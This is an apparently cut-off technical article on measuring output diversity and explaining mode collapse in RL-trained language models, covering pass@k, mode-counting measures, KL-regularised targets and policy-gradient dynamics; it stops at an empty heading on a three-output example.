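# Achieving diverse outputs from reward-maximising search and reinforcement learning policies

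## What counts as a diverse set of outputs, and how is it measured?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to raise its average reward. Reward-maximising search also seeks high rewards, but it does so by generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, without necessarily training anything. Many people who use these methods also want the good outputs to differ from one another. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of molecule generation, where the aim is to explore the whole space of molecules with some property, so candidates that all cluster in one area are a poor result. Similarly, a tester looking for faults in a program would rather find many different failures than the same one repeatedly.

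Machine-learning researchers call a loss of diversity "mode collapse", meaning that a system's good outputs concentrate on few of the available solutions. Neither diversity nor mode collapse has a settled measure, so two papers that both report a fall in diversity may have measured quite different things.

### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible output a probability. For a language model, the input is a prompt, such as a maths problem, and the output is a text written one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sampling means drawing an output at random according to those probabilities, so ten samples from one prompt may be ten different texts or nearly the same text ten times. A proposal policy is a policy that suggests candidates, such as solutions, test cases or attacks on another system, which something else then scores.

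In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the outputs. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an output gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and training aims to maximise the average reward over prompts and samples. The base model is the model before this training. Some recipes also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from the base model's and is weighted by a coefficient called beta. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty has become less common with RLVR, and many implementations switch it off.

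The usual training step is the policy-gradient update. The trainer samples an output y for a prompt x, then changes the network's parameters in proportion to

advantage × ∇ log π(y | x).

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely under the policy π. The advantage is the amount by which y scored above a baseline, typically an estimate of the average score on that prompt. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

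Much of the work on language models uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It needs no separate network to estimate the baseline. The trainer draws a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores them, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight outputs are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, apart from these additions, GRPO is the basic policy-gradient method with the group mean as its baseline. *Rewarding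 the Unlikely* (2025) points out that a group whose outputs are all correct or all wrong therefore produces no update, apart from the KL term.

### Four things called diversity

If a language model writes several hundred solutions to a set of maths problems, the solutions can differ in wording, method or final answer. The number of problems with at least one correct solution can also vary.

Differences in wording are the easiest to measure and the least informative. For example, a derivation that writes a line as y = mx + b and one that writes it as mx − y + b = 0 differ only in notation. A mathematician would be more likely to call two solutions different if they used different methods. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take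 different viewpoints (for example, coordinate geometry and synthetic geometry).

Different final answers are valuable only when a problem has several correct ones, as in scheduling or graph colouring. If a problem has only one correct answer, disagreement among samples means that some of them are wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread across the groups as a sign that the model is making things up. Because variety can come from wrong answers, several of the measures below cover only variety among correct outputs.

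The number of different problems solved is a property of the whole collection. Yue and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of k samples passes the check, and treat the share solved at large k as the boundary of what a model can do. Coverage commonly refers either to this share or to the share of known solutions to one problem that a method finds within a given budget. A model can increase the first kind of coverage while using a single method for each problem.

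### Deciding when two outputs are the same

A mode is a group of outputs that count as the same solution, or the same failure, under a stated rule. The rule has to be set before the modes are counted, because changing it can change the count even if the policy stays the same.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which a program returns both whether an answer is correct and which mode it belongs to. One of its tasks is to write a short Python function that returns, for each of the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. Two functions count as the same solution if they return the same four divisors. The number 18 has four such divisors and the others have two each, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. A coarser rule could treat a divisor and its partner (2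 and 9, in the case of 18) as the same choice, and then only two modes are left.

The choice between the fine and coarse rules can decide an experiment's result. On these Python tasks, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared two training methods by the number of distinct correct solutions in eight samples. At one difficulty level, the gap between the methods was 0.431 under the fine rule and 0.075 under the coarse one. At the next level, it was 0.419 under the fine rule and zero under the coarse one. With a differently worded prompt, the coarse-rule gaps were still 0.556 and 0.500, so the coarse rule did not always remove the difference. But the choice of rule, which no fact about the models could settle, heavily affected the size of the gap.

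Checking by program takes few resources, gives the same result every time and is unaffected by wording. It works only for tasks with executable or tightly structured answers, because someone must be able to write the check. It also compares only behaviour, so two Python functions built on unrelated ideas count as one mode if they return the same numbers.

For free text, many papers measure diversity as the distance between outputs. They count overlapping word sequences, or they compute an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then measure how far apart the embeddings are. Lee and colleagues compared both measures with human judgements. Seventeen annotators with engineering backgrounds labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions as same or different in approach, with two annotators per pair. Solutions that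 used different approaches could score as similar, partly because correct solutions to one problem restate the same conditions and format the answer the same way. The median word overlap was 61.2%. Light rewording also misled the measures, placing paraphrases of a single approach further apart than solutions that used different approaches. In a larger test, existing metrics could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

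The alternative is a model judge, a language model instructed to group solutions. The judge used by Lee and colleagues matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. It contradicted the labels on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators were unanimous, so it must have contradicted them on about 10 of the 16 disputed pairs. In this small sample, it was reliable on clear cases and close to useless on borderline ones. Other checks give similar figures. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a classifier for maths solutions that reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested consistency instead. When its judge grouped a subset of proofs separately, the result agreed with the grouping of the full set on about 88% of pairs. That judge grouped short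 summaries because full-length solutions gave less stable groups.

Judges also differ in how finely they distinguish solutions, because their instructions differ. *Poly-EPO* (2026) has its judge separate solutions by overall framework and by the techniques used at key intermediate steps, while *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore differences in sub-steps. The same batch of solutions would tend to yield more strategies under the first prompt, so counts from the two papers are not comparable. *NoveltyBench* (2025) treats two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, a criterion that suits creative writing better than proofs. Choosing a suitable criterion does not make a judge safe to train against. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a policy for variety as counted by one judge, a second judge found fewer approaches in its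 outputs than in those of a policy trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Measuring success over many attempts

The standard measure of problems solved is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability P, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k,

averaged over problems. In practice evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes n = 256 and reports the curve at several values of k up to 256, because accuracy on a single attempt and coverage at 256 attempts can move in opposite directions.

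On any one problem, pass@k depends only on P, so it doesn't measure how many modes the correct samples occupy. Another weakness is that at large k, any nonzero P, however small, pushes it toward 1. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 possible values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the base model scored a perfect 1. Guessing is therefore a concern for maths with short numeric answers, though it does not explain all the correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems their base model could solve, those with accuracy below 5%, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems. Lucky guesses are much less plausible for code that must pass a full set of tests.

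Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. A model that is right half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does one that is always right on half the problems and never on the rest. But the first model's Cover@τ falls from 1 at τ = 0.2 to 0 at τ = 0.8, while the second's is 0.5 at both thresholds. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1), which for large k are concentrated almost entirely at very low values of τ. Cover@τ corrects this problem but, like pass@k, does not distinguish between modes.

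### Measuring spread over modes

The obvious way to bring modes in is to count them. Write q for the share of a policy's correct outputs that belongs to a given mode. The expected number of distinct correct modes in k samples, or distinct@k, is the sum over modes of

1 − (1 − Pq)^k.

Ecologists call the same idea rarefaction, which *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* defines as the expected number of species in a sample of n individuals. This is the practical quantity for someone who will draw k samples and look through them. However, because P appears in the formula, a policy that becomes more accurate can score higher even if its shares stay the same or become more lopsided. Lee and colleagues remove this effect by counting approaches among a fixed number of correct samples.

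Pairwise correct-mode diversity, which d'Aliberti and colleagues use as their main measure, removes it in another way. It is the probability that two correct outputs belong to different modes:

1 − Σ q².

The probability that two randomly drawn correct outputs are different solutions is 0 when every correct output is the same solution and 1 − 1/m when m modes have equal shares. Estimating it requires at least two correct samples per problem, so hard problems drop out of the average, and two policies may be compared on different sets of problems. It is also nearly insensitive to rare modes. With two modes at 95% and 5%, it equals 0.095. Splitting the 5% into five modes of 1% each raises it only to 0.097, although the number of modes goes from two to six.

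The scale is awkward too, since going from two equal modes to four raises the value only from 0.50 to 0.75. The effective number of modes, 1 / Σ q², expresses the same information as the number of equally common modes that would give the same diversity, so it rises from 2 to 4 in this example. It belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* describes the family by how much weight each member gives to rare types. The plain count of types is at one end and gives a type seen once the same weight as one seen a thousand times. The exponential of entropy is in the middle, and 1 / Σ q², which strongly discounts rare types, is at the other end of the usual range. For the two-mode and six-mode cases just described, the count gives 2 and 6, the exponential of entropy gives 1.22 and 1.32, and 1 / Σ q² gives 1.10 and 1.11.

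Entropy is −Σ q log q, where q is each mode's share. It is 0 when all outputs fall in one mode and highest when all shares are equal. The formula applies to any distribution, so the policy entropy reported in a paper may measure spread over next tokens or over whole texts. Paraphrasing alone can raise either one without changing the spread over modes.

### Distances and archives

The mode-based measures don't account for how different the modes are. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* separates diversity into the number of types, the evenness of their shares and the distance between them (disparity). Hill numbers leave out disparity. Mean embedding distance, the average distance over all pairs in a set of outputs, includes it but has the wording problem already described. It can also favour clustered outputs over evenly spread ones. Mironov and Prokhorenkova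 place 16 points in a unit square. Four points on each corner give a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, whereas an even spread over the square gives 0.71. A search that maximised this measure would produce repeated copies of four solutions. The Vendi Score, a more elaborate measure that computes an effective number from pairwise similarities, is also flawed, because it can fall when one point moves away from all the others. None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined met all three of their basic requirements. They constructed two that do, but these require too much computation to use in practice.

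Quality-diversity methods search for solutions and keep the best one found in each of many regions of behaviour. They use a descriptor, a short list of measured features, to assign each solution to a cell of an archive. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes programs by a compressed embedding together with complexity, number of lines and programming style. Two measures of the archive are coverage, the fraction of cells that hold a solution, and the QD-score, the sum of the quality scores of the solutions held. Coverage counts a poor solution the same as an excellent one. The QD-score accounts for quality, but many mediocre solutions can outweigh a few excellent ones. Both measures depend on the descriptor. If it includes number of lines, a padded copy of an old program could fill a new cell. Both also describe what a search has accumulated,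 which may be very different from what a policy would produce in its next eight samples.

### Two policies compared

Suppose a problem has two modes. Policy A is right 90% of the time, and its correct answers split 95/5 between the modes. Policy B is right 50% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| pass@8 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
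| Distinct correct modes in 8 samples | 1.31 | 1.80 |
| Pairwise correct-mode diversity | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of modes, 1 / Σ q² | 1.10 | 2.00 |

Policy A produces its rarer mode with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 per sample, so eight samples include it only 31% of the time. Policy B produces each mode with probability 0.25, so eight samples include a given mode 90% of the time. The two policies have nearly the same pass@8, but A scores much better on single-attempt accuracy and B scores much better on both measures of spread.

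Which policy finds more distinct modes depends more on the number of samples than the table suggests. With two samples A is ahead, 1.07 to 0.88, because B so often returns nothing correct. With three B is slightly ahead, and with 64 both find nearly all the modes, averaging 1.95 for A and 2.00 for B. If A came from training a policy that was right 10% of the time with an even split between the two solutions, that earlier policy would have found 0.67 distinct correct modes in eight samples. Training would then have almost doubled the count while reducing pairwise diversity from 0.50 to 0.095. The trained policy would produce more distinct correct answers per batch only because it succeeds more often, and among its successes it would have nearly stopped using one of the two solutions.

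## Why does maximising expected reward not ask for diversity?

A policy that is right 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.90 under a right-or-wrong check. The figure is the same whether its correct answers split 95/5 between two solutions, split evenly, or never include the second solution at all. For a single prompt, the expected reward of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y and R(y) is the reward for y. This formula is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from output y to output z changes J by 0.01 × (R(z) − R(y)), however much probability z already has. The thousandth repetition of a solution therefore earns as much as the first.

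If three outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, an even split between the best two earns 0.95 on average, while always producing the best one earns 1.0. Expected reward is a weighted average of the outputs' rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and a policy can maximise it by always producing one best output. An objective that favours variety needs diminishing returns somewhere. The expected number of distinct correct modes in k samples has diminishing returns because a mode that appears twice in a batch counts once. Pass@k also has diminishing returns, but only in the total probability of being right, regardless of how that probability is divided among correct modes.

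When several outputs share the top reward, every mixture of them maximises expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that with a right-or-wrong reward, all policies that are always correct have the same expected reward. In the divisor task with 32 modes, a policy that always returns the same four divisors scores 1, as does a policy that uses all 32 combinations equally. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves the same result for its own setting and shows that adding a term for variation breaks the tie in favour of using every mode.

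An objective that does not reward diversity does not necessarily push a policy towards collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-return objective itself. This is clearly right when rewards differ, because any probability on the second-best output lowers the expected reward. But when outputs tie exactly for the highest reward, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, so a drift towards one of them must come from the updates that training uses to increase expected reward.

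### Problems in which a mixed policy earns more

Longer tasks usually have the same property. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a policy sees the current state and takes an action, and the reward and next state depend only on that state and action. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) starts from the known result that every finite MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. A language model answering a maths problem fits the MDP model because the prompt and the tokens written so far make up the whole state.

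The result fails when the policy cannot observe the state and has no memory. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that the policy cannot distinguish. In each state, one action gives a reward of +R and moves the system to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the system where it is. The action that gives +R is different in each state. A policy that always takes the same action receives +R at most once, then stays in one state and receives −R at every step. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability receives an average reward of zero.

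The reason is that the return is no longer linear in p, the probability that the policy takes the first action. The same p determines both what the policy does in a state and how often it ends up there. The long-run average reward is −R(1 − 2p)², which is −R when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum at p = 0.5. The best mixture need not be even. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) has a three-state example in which the best memoryless policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

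Memory works better than randomness here. In the two-state example, a policy that alternates between the actions loses R once at worst and then earns R at every step. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes a related case, in which the policy doesn't know which of two environments it is in. The reward is at the left end of a branching path in one environment and at the right end in the other. A deterministic policy without memory repeats the same route forever and earns about 1/2 on average, while the best policy with memory visits both ends and earns about 1. Varying the route is valuable in this problem, and a policy can do that just by remembering what has already failed. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) also shows that problems with hidden state always have an optimal memoryless policy of limited randomness.

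Hidden information alone does not make varied outputs optimal. Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain prompt want a formal poem and 40% want a comic one, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. If each person sees one poem and scores it 1 if it is the kind they wanted and 0 otherwise, a formal poem earns 0.6 on average and a comic one 0.4, so the policy with the highest expected reward writes only formal poems.

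Games against an opponent who adapts are the other exception. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose the opponent always plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Paper then earns 0.1 per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.1, so the best policy is to play paper every time. If the opponent instead learns the policy and plays the best reply to it, always playing paper earns −1, an even mix of rock and paper earns −0.5, and an even mix of all three moves earns 0, the most that any policy can guarantee. The quantity to maximise is now the worst case over the opponent's replies, which is not linear in the policy's probabilities. A tester whose developers fix each failure as it turns up is in a somewhat similar position. If the tested system stays the same throughout training, expected reward is again linear in the policy's probabilities, and repeating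 one failure is optimal.

### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty makes the objective curved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a policy π and the base model π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training with the penalty maximises

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Putting both terms under one sum gives

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

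The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, gives one:

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of G, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π‖G). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals G. Perfect optimisation would therefore produce G, the target distribution.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this known result to ask whether the target itself is diverse. Z cancels when one divides the target probabilities of two outputs, which leaves

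log [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

The odds between two outputs thus depend on the odds under the base model and on the reward gap divided by β.

Take two outputs that are equally likely under the base model, with rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the second term is 100, so the target favours the higher-reward output by e^100 to 1, or more than 10^43 to 1. If a learned reward model scored two equally good poems 0.1 apart, perfect training at this setting would effectively eliminate the lower-scoring one. In simulations, GX-Chen and colleagues found that policies at low β collapsed onto the highest-reward action. At high β, they covered the good actions better but also kept more probability on bad ones.

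*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the target gives every output some probability if the base model does. The premise is right, but that probability could be 10^-43, and no one will ever draw enough samples to see such an output.

When two outputs have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so the target keeps the base model's odds between them at every β. If the base model's correct answers split 95/5 between two solutions, so do the target's. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that changes these odds by raising the reward for good answers that the base model rarely gives.

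When correct answers earn equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's split between them. A 60/40 split stays 60/40, so the target's pairwise correct-mode diversity equals the base model's. The abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that equal verifiable rewards tend to produce targets concentrated on a single high-reward region, but this happens only when the base model's correct answers are already lopsided. If a measured policy is less diverse than its base model under equal rewards, the ideal target cannot be the explanation.

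An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues seems to show such an extra loss. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, these runs lost much more diversity than the optimum of their objective would.

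In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested GRPO in a simpler setting. Their simulated policy had 100 actions in four equal blocks, two of which earned the same reward. GRPO kept probability on both rewarded blocks at every positive β they tried. The target is therefore reachable in a small enough problem, and the failure with 1 and 2 is probably specific to training language models.

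The same simulation included self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. It collapsed onto whichever rewarded block the base model slightly favoured, and no KL penalty prevented this. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the optimum itself, where the odds between two correct answers equal the base model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on how much more the demonstrations raise the probability of one answer than of the other. If the base odds are 2 to 1 and the demonstrations on average favour the more common answer by a further factor of 2, the optimum without a penalty has odds of 4 to 1. Equal rewards preserve the base model's odds only if the objective distinguishes outputs by reward alone.

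The remaining case is a conflict between reward and familiarity. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two modes with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the log-probabilities under the base model are about −4.05 and −5.95. The base model therefore favours the worse mode by nearly 7 to 1. The two are equally likely in the target when β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.132. Their simulated policies did switch from one mode to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The log-ratio formula gives these odds:

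| β | Odds of the better mode against the worse one |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.15 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 to 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 10^10 to 1 |

Only a fairly narrow range of β gives a reasonable balance, and that range depends on the outputs' rewards and base probabilities, so one value of β cannot balance every pair of solutions to every prompt.

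### The filtered model

With a right-or-wrong reward, lowering β makes wrong outputs less likely without changing the relative probabilities of the correct ones. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong output also approaches zero, and Dymetman calls the limiting policy the filtered model. In one of his examples, five outputs have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model assigns these three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the other two zero. Among all policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

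How quickly the target approaches this limit depends on the base model's accuracy, because the target's odds of being correct are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that a target that is right 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore produce targets with very different accuracies in experiments that use different base models.

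A small KL penalty selects the filtered model from the infinitely many policies with perfect accuracy, but only by a very small margin. In the five-output example, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 for the filtered model and 2.30 for a policy that always gives the first answer. At β = 0.001, this difference amounts to 0.0016 in reward, so an improvement of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy would outweigh the advantage of keeping three answers over one.

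When policies are not perfectly accurate, a less diverse one can score higher on the objective. Dymetman compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers exactly as the filtered model does with one that is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Putting his numbers into the objective gives the second policy a higher score whenever β is below about 0.064.

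### When the model cannot represent the target

A real policy has to come from some family, such as all the settings of one neural network. The family may not contain the filtered model, in which case statisticians call it misspecified. The filtered model is hard to represent token by token because its probabilities at every branching point must account for the base model's chances of eventual success. Suppose the base model begins with coordinate geometry 20% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, and begins with another method 80% of the time and succeeds in one eighth. Correct answers from each method then make up a tenth of all outputs, so the filtered model must begin with each method half the time. A model can produce one memorised correct answer just by giving each successive token a high probability. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple checks,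 no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model.

He argues that lowering β in a misspecified family pushes training towards a few valid outputs, because producing these is the easiest way to gain accuracy. He says this is a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem, and illustrates it with a model small enough to calculate exactly. Outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid. The base model can use both earlier tokens when it produces the third, but the policy can use only the second, so it has no direct way to make the last token match the first.

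Gradient ascent on the exact objective, starting from as close to the base model as the policy family allows, produced a policy that at β = 0.2 put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models. At β = 0.02, the policies had an average validity of 0.996 and an average entropy of 0.23, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely sequences. The filtered model in the original run had an entropy of about 2.0, or about 7.4 equally likely sequences.

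The restriction on the policy explains the collapse from nine valid sequences to three, but not the further collapse to one. For a policy of this kind to be always valid, each middle token must determine the first and last tokens, so it can use at most three sequences. A policy that spreads over 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to their base probabilities is always valid and has a smaller KL divergence than one that always produces 000, so it scores higher at every positive β. The further collapse to one sequence must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent took.

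Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. When he gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. A large language model can represent a far richer family of distributions than this policy, and it's hard to say how much of any collapse there is due to misspecification and how much to the path of training.

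### Forward and reverse KL

Many papers explain collapse by the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The reverse KL from a policy π to a target G is KL(π‖G), and the forward KL is KL(G‖π). Reverse KL is usually described as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering. Suppose the target puts half its probability on each of two solutions and the policy produces only the first. The forward KL is infinite because the policy gives the second solution zero probability, while the reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this asymmetry to explain why pretraining, which minimises a forward KL from the training text, produces models that give some probability to a broad range of texts.

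Reverse KL penalises a policy for collapsing to a single mode, although *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image-generating diffusion models, claims otherwise. If the target splits 50/50 between two solutions and the policy produces only one, the missing solution adds nothing to the sum, but the overused one adds 0.69. The penalty is small when the missing solution is rare. If the target splits 95/5, dropping the rarer solution gives a penalty of only 0.05.

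The usual summary holds when the family is too restricted to match the target. The standard illustration, which *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) reproduces, fits a curve with one peak to a target with two. Minimising reverse KL puts the peak on one of the target's peaks, while minimising forward KL gives a broad curve that covers both peaks and the gap between them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast disappears if the family is flexible enough to match the target exactly. Both divergences are then zero when the policy equals the target, so perfectly optimising either gives the same policy.

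Pinsker's inequality extends this to near matches. If the KL divergence is below δ, no output's probability differs between policy and target by more than √(δ/2). This holds for both forward and reverse KL, although *TMPO* presents it as a guarantee that only forward KL offers. The bound is weak for rare modes. A divergence of 0.02 allows differences of up to 0.1, so the inequality alone can't rule out that the policy almost never produces a solution with a 5% share of the target.

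There is a further complication in reinforcement learning, because "forward" and "reverse" may describe the penalty, which compares the policy with the base model rather than with the target. Replacing the usual penalty with a forward one, KL(π₀‖π), changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it becomes

G_fwd(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also show that training with this penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL from any fixed target, so the mode-covering intuition does not carry over automatically. With equal rewards, the denominators are equal and the base model's odds again stay the same.

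When rewards are unequal, the choice of penalty matters more than their summary suggests, since they say that coverage depends mainly on other factors. Take again two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, at β = 0.001. The usual penalty gave odds of more than 10^43 to 1 in favour of the higher-reward output. Solving for Λ under the forward penalty gives odds of about 200 to 1. Both targets are heavily concentrated, but 64 samples from the second have about a 27% chance of including the lower-reward output.

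Whether large language models count as flexible depends on the task and on how well training works. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the two directions of KL divergence agree given enough capacity and exact optimisation, but that these conditions rarely hold when a small language model learns to imitate a larger one. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually has the same architecture as its base model, so the capacity gap is less obvious, though Dymetman's argument about the filtered model still applies.

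For a right-or-wrong reward, the filtered model cannot serve as a reverse-KL target. It gives wrong answers zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that is ever wrong. The forward KL remains finite, and some methods train on it directly. When the policy must come from a restricted family, the added coverage can greatly reduce accuracy. Across Dymetman's eight base models, the policy that minimised the forward KL came much closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policies did, with a divergence of 0.95 against 5.86, but only 43% of its outputs were valid.

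## Why does training settle on one solution when several are equally good?

If two solutions earn the same reward, expected reward doesn't depend on which one the policy produces, and a KL penalty keeps their relative odds the same as in the base model. Any further drift towards one of them must come from how training updates the policy. Suppose a policy produces one correct solution, A, half the time and another, B, 30% of the time. A batch of ten samples will contain about five copies of A and three of B. Every correct output gets the same advantage, so A's probability is raised five times and B's three times. A's lead grows, the next batch contains more copies of A, and the cycle repeats.

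In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) describe the end of the cycle, when B's probability is far below 1/K (where K is the number of samples per prompt) and most batches don't contain B. With 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 1% turns up in 15% of batches, and one with 0.1% in fewer than 2%. Training on a batch without B doesn't raise B's probability, but it does raise the probability of the correct solutions in that batch. For a simplified model in which each solution has its own adjustable score, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the average size of the update to a solution's score shrinks to zero as its probability does.

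Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this stage irreversible. The probability of B never reaches exactly zero in their model, and if B were sampled even once by chance, it would receive a positive update. In a neural network, the solutions also share parameters, so training on A can raise or lower the probability of B even when B isn't sampled.

### The equation behind the loop

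The simplified model is a softmax policy. Each output i has a score zᵢ, called a logit, and its probability pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all outputs. Exact gradient ascent on the expected reward J changes each logit at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − J),

where rᵢ is the output's reward and rᵢ − J is its advantage aᵢ. The factor pᵢ reflects how often the policy produces the output. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu subtract two of these rates to get their main theorem:

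d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

For two outputs with the same reward r, the right-hand side is (pᵢ − pⱼ)(r − J). It is positive whenever i is likelier than j and some other output still earns less than r. The likelier output therefore keeps extending its lead while errors remain, because the gradient moves most of the probability taken from wrong answers to whichever correct answer is already ahead. *Anchored Policy Optimization* makes the related point that penalising a language model's mistakes strengthens the approach that already dominates.

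Sinha and colleagues' equation is correct, but most of the conclusions they draw from it fail in an example with only three outputs. They conclude that probability ratios grow exponentially and that the policy inevitably collapses onto a few outcomes, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

### Three outputs

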